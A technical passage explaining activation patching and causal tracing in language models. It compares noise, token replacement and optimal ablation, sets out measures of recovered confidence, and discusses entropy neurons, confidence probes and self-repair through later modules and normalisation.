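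Zhang and Nanda explicitly do not claim that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated, and noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. In one experiment, they gave GPT-J two solved arithmetic problems and a third to complete. They corrupted the two numbers in the third problem and restored single MLPs at the last token. For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. So a researcher can't correct old noise results by scaling them all down.

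### What noise does to a known circuit

Zhang and Nanda looked for direct evidence of malfunction in a task where Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads involved. GPT-2 small should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some of the heads, called name movers, attend to a name at the last token and copy it into the prediction. Others, called S-inhibition heads, send output to the name movers that steers them away from the repeated name.

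Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" either by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary". The replacement makes "John" the right answer. They averaged their results over 500 prompts. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Under replacement, the attention pattern was the same with the two names swapped. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

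The split alone is weak evidence that the heads have broken down. Once the second name is unreadable, the prompt no longer indicates which of the two names is the answer, so working heads might also split their attention between them.

A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine what the name movers do. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, the logit difference recovered to 1.04 under replacement but only to 0.49 under noise. The name movers' attention returned nearly to normal under replacement but not under noise. The restored heads supplied the same clean values in both cases, so something else in the noisy run must have interfered. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise reaches the name movers by other routes, though they call their evidence tentative.

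One head in the first layer normally helps with the task by detecting that "John" occurs twice. Under noise it received a negative score, as if it hurt the prediction, which never happened under replacement. This head reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention from the second "John" to the first had largely disappeared.

The choice of tokens mattered at least as much as the choice between noise and replacement. With the second "John" corrupted, every combination of corruption method and measure missed at least two of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, noise revealed all three name movers on every measure they tried, while replacement missed two when the measure was probability. Neither method still flagged the S-inhibition heads. Corrupting the second "John" traces how the model determines which name is the answer, while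 corrupting the first two names traces how it copies a name. Meng and colleagues' extra-token test always corrupted the whole subject, so it covers only a small part of the choice of tokens.

Noise did worst on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. The heads identified with noise mostly differed from those identified with replacement, and they fitted earlier findings poorly. However, two heads appeared under both corruptions and on every measure. Similarly, in a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions, noise often gave cluttered results, but the two heads with the largest effects usually ranked highest. Large effects may therefore depend less on the choice of corruption than small ones do, though three small tasks aren't enough to establish this.

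### Models can detect the noise

An experiment in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) also bears on this objection. The researchers perturbed the activations at one sentence of a prompt in eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They used either Gaussian noise or dropout, which sets random entries to zero and scales up the rest, and then asked the model about the perturbation.

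When asked which of two sentences in the prompt had been perturbed, every model reached at least about 80% accuracy at suitable perturbation strengths, and most were perfect. Under equally strong perturbations, the models still answered simple questions, such as which sentence was about animals, with at least 95% accuracy, so they weren't simply choosing the noisy sentence whatever the question.

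Telling noise from dropout was much harder. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved steadily as both perturbations grew stronger, and results depended heavily on how the options were worded. Qwen3-32B identified noise in at most 14.5% of cases when the options were "dropout" and "noise", but reached 86.7% when they were "masking" and "jitter". Most of the other models learned the distinction from a few labelled examples in the prompt.

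In causal tracing, noise removes information, but it also adds a signal that later layers can use. Restoring a clean state might therefore raise the model's confidence partly by removing that signal, even if the state carries no information about the subject. Token replacement does not add this signal, because its prompts are ordinary text.

The experiment doesn't show that this happens in factual recall. Fornasiere and colleagues added noise to the attention and MLP outputs of every layer, while causal tracing adds it once, to the input embeddings. They also kept the noise weak enough that the models could still answer easy questions, whereas causal tracing needs noise strong enough to stop the model from giving the correct answer. Detection in models of 8 billion parameters or more is also weak evidence about the much smaller GPT-2 XL.

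### Optimal ablation

Replacement needs a suitable partner for every prompt. Li and Janson propose an alternative that needs none in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They ask how well a model could perform without a given component, and distinguish two ways in which overwriting an activation does harm. Deletion removes information about the input, and only this harm measures what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or enters a state it never encountered in training.

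Their solution is to replace the component's value with a constant, the same for every prompt, chosen to do as little harm as possible:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathcal{L}(M_A(x, a),\, M(x))\,\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M_A(x, a)$ is its output with component $A$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. The constant can't carry information about the individual prompt, so using it removes all the information $A$ carried about that prompt. No other filler that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss. Even a randomly drawn filler can't, because its expected loss is an average over the possible fillers, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Any extra loss from another such filler must therefore come from spoofing.

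The extra loss is often large. In the name-completion task, Li and Janson overwrote attention heads and MLPs one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 33% as much loss as substituting the average activation, and 18% as much as substituting an activation from another prompt. Li and Janson class Gaussian noise as partial ablation because the noisy value still depends on the original.

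To apply the idea to causal tracing, they replaced the subject's token embeddings with a constant trained on 60% of a set of factual prompts, then tested GPT-2 XL on the rest. Average confidence was 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The higher confidence with noise than with the constant fits the calculation above, in which part of the subject's information survives the noise.

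The maps also became sharper. The table gives the share of lost confidence that restoring five adjacent attention layers at the last prompt token recovered:

| Restored attention layers | Noise | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Best window (layers 30–34 under optimal ablation) | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average of windows centred on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

Three single attention layers (30, 32 and 34) each recovered more than 8% under optimal ablation, much more than the other layers did. Meng and colleagues had restored windows of layers because single modules recovered almost nothing under noise. The optimal ablation result suggests that the noise was partly responsible for that low recovery.

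The 42.6% is harder to interpret than it looks because Li and Janson train a separate constant for each component they restore, chosen to maximise recovery once that component is clean. The score is therefore close to the best recovery that any uninformative filler would allow, and some increase over noise is expected from the method alone. But the same training could also have raised the scores of layers 15 to 23, and those fell to a quarter of their level under noise. Tuning alone is unlikely to produce that contrast, so the sharper map is probably closer to the truth, at least for attention at the last token.

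### When noise is still a reasonable choice

Recent studies use different corruptions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* and *Trust, but Don't Verify* kept the three-standard-deviation noise. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses the same corrupt-and-restore procedure but replaces the answer's token embeddings with their averages over 100 other trials. An average embedding adds no randomness, but it doesn't belong to a real token either, so it can still give misleading results. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), on transformers that fit formulas to data, rejects zeros and noise as off-distribution. It sets out to compare average activations with activations from altered inputs, partly because earlier comparisons were lacking.

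Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement whenever it is possible, and their evidence supports that for a study of one well-defined task. Some behaviours, however, have no natural counterpart to use as the second prompt. When there is one, the two prompts must line up token by token, or the experimenter can't tell which clean activation belongs where. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) tested how models recover from four kinds of damaged text, but it could use activation patching only for replaced and misspelled words, because dropped words and added distractors changed the number of tokens. It also had to exclude examples of replaced and misspelled words when the tokenizer split the damaged text into a different number of pieces. Names are hard to match too, since a replacement for "Madame de Montesson" needs the same number of tokens and must refer to someone with a comparable role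 and a different place of death.

Adding noise requires only the prompt itself, so it suits a first survey of hundreds of varied facts. It also suits comparisons with older maps made in the same way. Optimal ablation does not require paired prompts either, but it does require a training set and a new optimisation for every component or window. Researchers who use noise should report its absolute size and the rule used to set it, average over several draws, and repeat the main result with token replacement on the prompts that allow it.

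## Measuring how much confidence returns

Clean, corrupted and restored runs produce three sets of logits, which a researcher must reduce to one score per site. Researchers commonly use several different scores, which can rank different sites highest. Even when the scores rank the same site highest, a higher score may only mean that the model assigns more probability to a guess.

### Four ways to score a restored run

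The simplest score is the probability gain, which is Meng and colleagues' indirect effect.

The logit difference compares the right answer $r$ with one chosen wrong answer $r'$:

$$\mathrm{LD} = z_r - z_{r'} = \log \frac{p_r}{p_{r'}}$$

The effect of a restoration is the rise in this quantity. Replacing tokens gives an obvious wrong answer, such as Rome when the new subject is the Colosseum. Because adding noise doesn't, Zhang and Nanda used the wrong answer from the matching replacement prompt.

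The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes in every token in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_i P_{\text{clean}}(i) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(i)}{P(i)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The effect of a restoration is how much it reduces the divergence.

Fractional recovery rescales any such measure $M$ so that 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run:

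$$\frac{M_{\text{restored}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose again that the vocabulary has three cities, with clean logits of 5 for Seattle, 3 for Paris and 2 for Rome. The corruption lowers Seattle's logit to 3, a restoration raises it to 4, and the other two logits don't change.

| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
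| Probability of Seattle | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 58% |
| Logit difference, Seattle minus Paris | 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 79% |

The restoration undid exactly half of the damage to the logit. KL divergence gives the highest recovery figure because it grows roughly with the square of a small discrepancy, so halving the discrepancy removes about three quarters of the divergence.

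### How the measure can move the site

The log-odds of an answer with probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raising the answer's logit by 2, with all other logits fixed, always raises its log-odds by 2. The increase in its probability depends on the starting probability. It is about 6 percentage points from 1%, 38 from 50% and 8.5 from 90%.

The choice between log-odds and probability can change which layer has the largest average effect over many prompts. Suppose that in half of the prompts the corrupted run gives the answer a probability of 1%, and restoring layer 10 raises its log-odds by 3, while restoring layer 20 has no effect. In the other half, the corrupted run gives the answer 50%, and restoring layer 20 raises its log-odds by 1.5, while restoring layer 10 has no effect. Averaged over all prompts, layer 10 has twice the effect of layer 20 in log-odds (1.5 against 0.75) but half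 the effect in probability (7.9 percentage points against 15.9).

Within a single prompt, probability and log-odds rank the sites in the same order because each rises with the other, but the relative gaps between sites can differ. If the answer starts at a probability of 1%, a site that adds 4 to the answer's log-odds raises its probability by 34.5 percentage points, nearly six times as much as a site that adds 2. A map therefore looks more concentrated in probability than in log-odds when the corrupted run leaves little confidence in the answer.

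Zhang and Nanda found a difference in that direction in GPT-2 XL. They restored windows of five MLPs at every token position, added up the effects over all layers, and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

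Measured by probability, restoring states at the last subject token had a larger effect than restoring them at the middle tokens, under both noise and replacement. Measured by logit difference, the last subject token had only a slightly larger effect under replacement, and a smaller one under noise. The choice of measure shifted the ratio between the two effects in the same direction for other window sizes, and Zhang and Nanda found the same pattern in GPT-J.

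This weakens the claim that the last subject token scores far higher than the rest of the name, but it largely doesn't test whether that token's scores peak in the middle layers. The totals include the first few layers, which score high on any task. The 0.77 also depends on a borrowed wrong answer, and there is no particular reason to expect the model to give that answer a high probability after noise.

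### Harmful heads and a floor at zero

Some modules lower the score of the right answer, so restoring their clean output should make the prediction worse. Two attention heads in GPT-2 small do this when the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

With token replacement, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. A probability can't fall below zero, so restoring a module could lower this average by at most 0.03. The threshold for detection was a drop of 0.027, and one of the two harmful heads caused a drop of only 0.022, so it was missed. With noise, the right name's probability was 0.13, so it could fall further, and both heads were detected.

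Zhang and Nanda then replaced all three names in the sentence with unrelated ones, which cut the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Neither harmful head was detectable using probability, but both were still detectable using the logit difference, because it has no lower bound.

They also recommend the logit difference because subtracting one name's logit from another's cancels the contribution of any head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head does nothing to select the right name, but it would still raise that name's probability.

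The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises when the logit of the chosen wrong answer falls. In Arora's corrupted run on the Space Needle prompt, Seattle had a probability of 2.6% and Toronto about 3%. A restoration that only lowered Toronto's logit by 2 would increase the logit difference as much as one that raised Seattle's logit by 2, but Seattle's probability would only go from 2.6% to 2.7%. After adding noise, a researcher does better to report both the probability and the logit difference.

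### When the noise barely hurts

Fractional recovery makes prompts and models with different baselines easier to compare, but it becomes unstable when the total effect is close to zero. If a fact has a clean confidence of 0.300, noise lowers it to 0.299, and a restoration brings it to 0.320, fractional recovery is 2,100%. Averaging that fact with 99 others that each recover 50% gives 70.5%. If the noise had raised confidence to 0.301 instead, the same restored value would have scored −1,900%.

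Researchers handle such cases in different ways. *Trust, but Don't Verify* caps its scores at the 5th and 95th percentiles, which is known as winsorising. No token is the right answer in that study, so it measures the expected first digit of the model's estimate instead:

$$\hat{E} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(d)$$

The most extreme recovery values came from a scenario about advertising returns, where noise hardly changed the model's confidence on some prompts. Winsorising limits how far such prompts can pull the average but doesn't remove them. If more than 5% of the scores at one end are unreliable, the cap itself is set at an unreliable score.

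Filtering out some facts before the calculation can reduce the number of unstable ratios. In a comparison of models at equal clean confidence, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* leaves out facts whose clean confidence is below 0.1, since their confidence can't fall far. But a fact with a clean confidence of 0.90 and a corrupted confidence of 0.89 passes this filter and still gives an unstable ratio. Requiring a minimum total effect would address the problem more directly, though the results would then describe only facts whose confidence falls by at least that minimum.

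A third option is to divide the average gain by the average total effect. The 35% and 47% for layer 15 of GPT-2 XL were calculated this way. A single fact with a near-zero total effect can't dominate these ratios, but they give the most weight to facts for which confidence fell the most.

### Comparing models at equal confidence

Measuring recovery as a fraction doesn't remove every effect of the baseline. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides, with two left-to-right models of similar size, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. Restoration at the last subject token recovered a smaller fraction of confidence in the masked models. Their average clean confidence was also lower, at 0.54 in LLaDA compared with 0.71 in LLaMA-3, and 0.45 in Dream compared with 0.49 in Qwen2.5.

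Lower confidence could have caused the weaker recovery. When the researchers sorted each model's facts into thirds by clean confidence, the peak was higher in the top third than in the bottom third in all four models. In LLaDA, for example, it was 31.0% in the top third and 17.7% in the bottom third. The location of the peak stayed the same.

They therefore divided the facts into nine bins of clean confidence and compared the models within each bin. Three of the bins show the range. The figures are peak fractional recovery at the last subject token:

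| Clean confidence | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 76% | 19% | 66% | 41% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The masked model had the lower peak in all nine bins for both pairs. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% of LLaMA-3's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% of Qwen2.5's. Some bins are small (LLaMA-3 has only 32 facts between 0.2 and 0.3), but chance is unlikely to produce the same result in all 18 comparisons.

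The check rules out clean confidence as the main explanation, but it does not match the models on how much confidence the noise removes. If two models both start at 55% and noise lowers one to 1% and the other to 20%, a restoration that raises the log-odds by 1 recovers about 3% of the loss in the first model and 58% in the second. Each model also contributes only the facts it predicts correctly, so the facts within a bin differ between models. The researchers conclude that recall in the masked models is spread over more layers and positions, but a difference in corrupted confidence could also account for part of the gap.

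### Neurons that change confidence but not the answer

All of these measures describe the output, and a model can raise its confidence in an answer without any new information about the subject. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons that do little besides adjust the model's confidence. A neuron here is one entry of the vector between an MLP's two matrices. It adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the token's hidden state.

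Earlier researchers found neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 whose output vectors were unusually large but barely changed the logits, and named them entropy neurons. (Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability.) Training penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful. Stolfo and colleagues traced their effect to the final normalisation.

In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. It nearly ignores about a dozen directions in the hidden state, so anything written along those directions hardly reaches the logits, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively there. Their output does make the state larger, however, which raises the divisor in the final normalisation. If $x$ is the final state with its mean removed, $s$ is the divisor and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, the logits are approximately

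$$z = W_U \frac{x}{s}$$

Now let a neuron add a vector $v$ in one of the ignored directions. The divisor grows to $s'$, while $W_U v$ is close to zero, so

$$z' = W_U \frac{x + v}{s'} \approx \frac{s}{s'}\, z$$

Every logit shrinks by about the same factor. If the divisor doubles, logits of 5, 3 and 2 for Seattle, Paris and Rome become 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Seattle stays in first place, but its probability drops from 84% to 63%.

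To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average over a sample of text (mean ablation) and measured how much the model's loss changed, in either direction. The loss is the negative log-probability of the actual next token. They did this on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen at its original value. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and for some of them nearly all of it, so these neurons act mainly through the divisor.

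The same kind of neuron appeared in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B. In LLaMA 2, ablating these neurons changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed the top prediction. They seem to act as a hedge. When GPT-2 continues a repeated passage, they lower its confidence, which limits the loss if the continuation is wrong.

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that push the output towards or away from the word frequencies in the training text. A shift towards frequent words favours a common answer such as "London" over a rare one, whatever the subject of the prompt.

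A restored activation could act on either kind of neuron. If it reduced the output of entropy neurons in a run where the right answer was already leading, confidence would rise although the model had retrieved nothing. The logit difference gives no protection, because doubling all the logits doubles the difference between any two of them. Freezing the divisor at its corrupted value would reveal this effect. (The divisor can also produce a form of self-repair, since removing a large output shrinks it and so amplifies whatever remains.)

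Rescaling leaves the order of the tokens almost unchanged, so it cannot explain a large change in rank. If several cities ranked above Seattle in the corrupted run and Seattle ranks first in the restored run, the restoration must have done more than sharpen the distribution. The rank of the right answer is therefore worth reporting alongside its probability. No one has shown that entropy neurons account for the sites that Meng and colleagues found.

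### Tracing whether the model expects to be right

A model's probability for an answer is also a poor guide to how likely the answer is to be right. "Paris" may get a low probability because the model is unsure of the city, or because it is about to write "The city of Paris" instead. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced an estimate of correctness separately from the answer's probability in eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

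Their estimate came from a probe called P(IK), for "probability that I know". They had each model answer each training question 32 times and recorded the proportion of correct answers. They then trained a classifier to predict that proportion from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. If a model answers a question correctly 47% of the time, the probe should output 0.47.

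For the tracing they used 100 questions about facts and replaced the subject's embeddings with zeros instead of adding noise. In each restored run they recorded $m$, the probability of the right answer's first token, and $p$, the probe's output. If the same parts of the network determine both, a restoration should recover the same fraction of each:

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

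Teplica and colleagues used this equation to predict $m$ from $p$ at every site. They kept only questions with a clean answer probability above 0.05, because otherwise $m$ has almost no room to vary. In most cases the prediction accounted for more than 60% of the variance in $m$, and in nearly all cases it did better than predictions made after randomly shuffling the sites. When the prediction was off, the restoration had usually moved the probe further than it moved the answer.

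Teplica and colleagues conclude that largely the same circuits produce the answer and the information about uncertainty. But some of the agreement follows from the design. The probe reads the state from which the model computes its answer, so the two must agree wherever the architecture fixes the result, as it does at the last token in the final layers and at tokens before the subject. Agreement at these sites raises the score but is not evidence of how the model estimates its own knowledge. In a second test, which involved no restoration, the researchers removed single modules from otherwise intact runs. The change in the probe's output predicted the loss of accuracy less well in this test, explaining a median of 33% of the variance.

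The answer's probability and the probe's output sometimes moved in opposite directions. When Gemma 2 9B was asked who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" lowered the probability of the right answer, also "Google", below its level in the corrupted run, but raised the probe's output. This often happened when the answer appeared in the question. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the model has circuitry that stops it from copying words from the prompt, much like the harmful heads in GPT-2 small. A researcher who measured only the answer's probability would conclude that restoring the token was harmful, even though it brought back a signal that the model could answer correctly.

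### Confidence stated in words

Researchers can also ask a chatbot to rate its own confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* gave Gemma 3 27B a question and the model's earlier answer, and asked it to rate that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each step began with a different token, so the researchers could measure a logit difference, which is the logit of the model's original rating minus the average logit of the other nine.

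These ratings were only weakly related to the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A regression on six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and minimum, explained only 10% of the variation in the ratings. The ratings were also somewhat unstable, with a correlation of 0.63 between two runs that used different prompts. But one run's ratings still explained 40% of the variation in the other's, four times as much as the token probabilities did.

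To trace the ratings, the researchers chose trials with high stated confidence and replaced the answer's embeddings with averages, which dropped the rating to the lowest step. They then restored one hidden state at a time. The state at the line break right after the answer recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence at layer 25, while the state at the next token recovered none (−1.4%). The state at the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of it, but only in later layers, as the architecture requires.

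The line break comes before the request for a rating, and attention only draws on the current and earlier tokens, so the model had begun to assess the answer before the request. Another experiment supports this reading. When the researchers copied the line-break state from a trial with low stated confidence into one with high confidence, the rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between trials with similar ratings had much less effect, so the state carries information about confidence as well as the content of the answer.

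By contrast, interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model chose its first word, did not affect the rating. This does not necessarily contradict the shared circuits that Teplica and colleagues found. Before the model answers, their probe estimates how often it will be right, while a stated rating is the model's assessment of one particular answer it has already given.

The researchers also replaced the line-break state in intact runs with an average over other trials, which they call "noising" although it involves no random noise. In Gemma, this partly disrupted the ratings. They also tested Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. After they had corrupted the question, the reasoning and the answer, restoring the line-break state brought back a substantial part of the stated confidence. But replacing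 that state in an intact run had no more effect than doing the same at the next token.

Restoring the line-break state was enough to bring back some confidence, but the model could express confidence without it, and probes suggested why. In Magistral, information about the coming rating built up over the written reasoning, and by the end of the reasoning it was about as easy to decode as at the line break. In an intact run, the last token of the prompt can therefore use the reasoning directly, so losing the line-break state has little effect. In the corrupted run, the reasoning was damaged too, so the restored line break was the only good source of that information left.

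## How later modules compensate when a component is removed

Magistral did not need the line-break state because it already had another source of the same information. In self-repair, by contrast, later modules change their outputs after the damage.

McGrath and colleagues studied this compensation in Chinchilla after two measures of a module's importance disagreed. They measured the module's direct effect on the answer's logit and how far that logit fell when they overwrote the module's output. Overwriting removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later modules that use the output, so they expected the logit to fall by at least the size of the direct effect. But for most prompts and layers, it fell by less.

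### Crediting the repair to modules

To find the modules responsible, a researcher runs the prompt once intact and once with the output of a single attention sublayer overwritten. In both runs the researcher records every later module's direct effect on the logit of the intact model's top token. The change for one module is

$$\Delta \mathrm{DE} = \mathrm{DE}_{\text{damaged}} - \mathrm{DE}_{\text{intact}}$$

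If the overwritten sublayer is in layer $k$ of $L$, the sum of these changes is the compensatory effect:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta \mathrm{DE}\big(a^{(l)}\big) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta \mathrm{DE}\big(m^{(l)}\big)$$

The MLP sum starts at layer $k$ itself because that layer's MLP comes after its attention. Suppose one later attention sublayer's direct effect rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and one later MLP's rises from −1.0 to −0.6. The compensatory effect is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, even though the MLP still lowers the answer's logit.

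McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation, replacing each sublayer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and averaging the results. A single replacement gave erratic results, but the average came close to removing the sublayer's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, get the total repair by subtraction:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

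In Rushing and Nanda's example, an attention head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit. When a researcher removes the head, the logit falls by only 0.2, so the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, the result would be −0.3, which they count as breakage because later components did worse without the head's output.

### Takeover and weaker erasure in Chinchilla

McGrath and colleagues removed each layer's attention and MLP outputs in turn on 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. Early attention sublayers had almost no direct effect on the prediction, but removing them damaged it a lot, presumably because later modules depend on their outputs. When a module in a late layer is removed, few modules remain after it that could compensate.

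In the layers in between, compensation closely followed the size of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the attention sublayer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensatory effect across prompts. The slope of the fit, rather than this percentage, measures how much of the loss was repaired. It was below one at every layer after 13, so the repair was incomplete.

Two responses contribute to the 70% recovery at middle layers. In the first, a later attention sublayer contributes more to the answer. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention at layer 18 on one prompt, attention at layer 20 added much more to the answer than before, while the other attention sublayers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect. The second response comes from late MLPs that lower the top token's logit in the intact model, which they call erasure. When the attention output that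 supports the token is missing, these MLPs lower its logit less.

A toy model shows why the difference between erasure and takeover matters. Suppose the output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is one module's contribution and $f$ is a later module's response. In the intact model $x = u$, and removing the first module sets $x = 0$. With perfect erasure, $f = -x$, so $y$ is always 0. With perfect takeover, $f$ is 0 when the first module is present and $u$ when it is removed, so $y$ is always $u$. Removing the first module leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though the module was producing the answer under takeover and its contribution was being cancelled under erasure.

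Attention accounted for more of the response to damage in earlier layers, but by layer 22 the MLPs' response was the better predictor. At layer 23, nearly all of the response came from the erasing MLPs. The 92% often associated with the Hydra effect mostly reflects MLPs that erase less.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole sublayer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda instead removed individual heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset. Most heads make a large contribution on only a few tokens, so they also separately examined the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

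For many heads in later layers, removing the head led to repair on average, though the repair was usually partial. On individual tokens, it ranged from almost none to more than the head's original direct effect, in which case removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relation to how much the logit changed. A rule such as "later modules restore 70%" therefore does not carry over from Chinchilla to single heads on ordinary text.

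Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. That model computes attention and MLP outputs in parallel, so no module comes after those heads. Something other than a module must have compensated for their removal.

### Repair by normalisation

Only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain at that point. Let $r$ be the last token's final state, $u$ the direction that the unembedding uses for the answer, and $S$ the divisor in the normalisation. The answer's logit is

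$$z = \frac{r \cdot u}{S}$$

Removing a last-layer head changes the state by some vector $\delta$ and the divisor to $S'$. Measured with the old divisor, the head's direct effect changes by $\Delta\mathrm{DE} = \delta \cdot u / S$. The new logit is

$$z' = \frac{(r + \delta) \cdot u}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\,(z + \Delta\mathrm{DE})$$

Subtracting $z$ gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\, \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

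Self-repair is what remains after subtracting $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ as well:

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(z + \Delta\mathrm{DE})$$

If the head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the state, removing it makes the state shorter. The divisor then shrinks, which scales up everything that remains. For example, if the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the divisor falls so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the repair is 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, or 38% of the head's contribution. A small change in the divisor has a large effect because it scales the whole logit, most of which came from other modules.

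Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank in 91% of cases when the replacement was the head's output on other text, in 99% when it was an average output, and in all cases when it was zeros. Zeros can shorten the state a great deal, which is a good reason to avoid them.

Across models and layers, normalisation alone recovered about 30% of a head's direct effect. This rough figure covers only each head's top 2% of tokens, and Rushing and Nanda capped the recovered share between 0 and 100% on every token because the raw ratios were often extreme. They note that an average of 30% could partly mean that normalisation makes up for the entire head in 30% of cases. In their introduction, they also describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, but they calculated it by dividing by the head's direct effect.

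Later studies found a smaller role for normalisation when they measured the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten heads that help GPT-2 XL complete a sentence with the right name. The model recovered 0.97 logits of the lost logit difference, and normalisation supplied about 0.14 of that. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), where models judged statements true or false, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation examined. The choice of measure probably explains part of the contrast with earlier results, because when normalisation divides by a smaller number, the wrong answer's logit is scaled up too. A 2% change adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only 0.08 to a logit difference of 4.

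### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to single MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right token's logit and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting 0.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0, and the measured repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It requires the neuron to respond to the head, because if an earlier module drives both, removing the head leaves the neuron's −0.7 in place and there is no repair.

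Researchers removed an attention head just before the final MLP in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where that MLP compensated most. The neuron that contributed most to the repair usually directly lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run, and lowered it less after the head was removed. The MLP as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only the whole MLP would have missed the erasure inside it.

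Anti-erasure is sparse, in that a few neurons often produce much of the repair. In Llama-7B, where each MLP has 11,008 neurons, the top neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases studied. But different neurons do this on different prompts. After the Pythia-160M head was removed, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens. Perhaps 40% of the neurons in a final MLP also change by small amounts that largely cancel out, so the few strongest can appear to repair more than the whole sublayer does.

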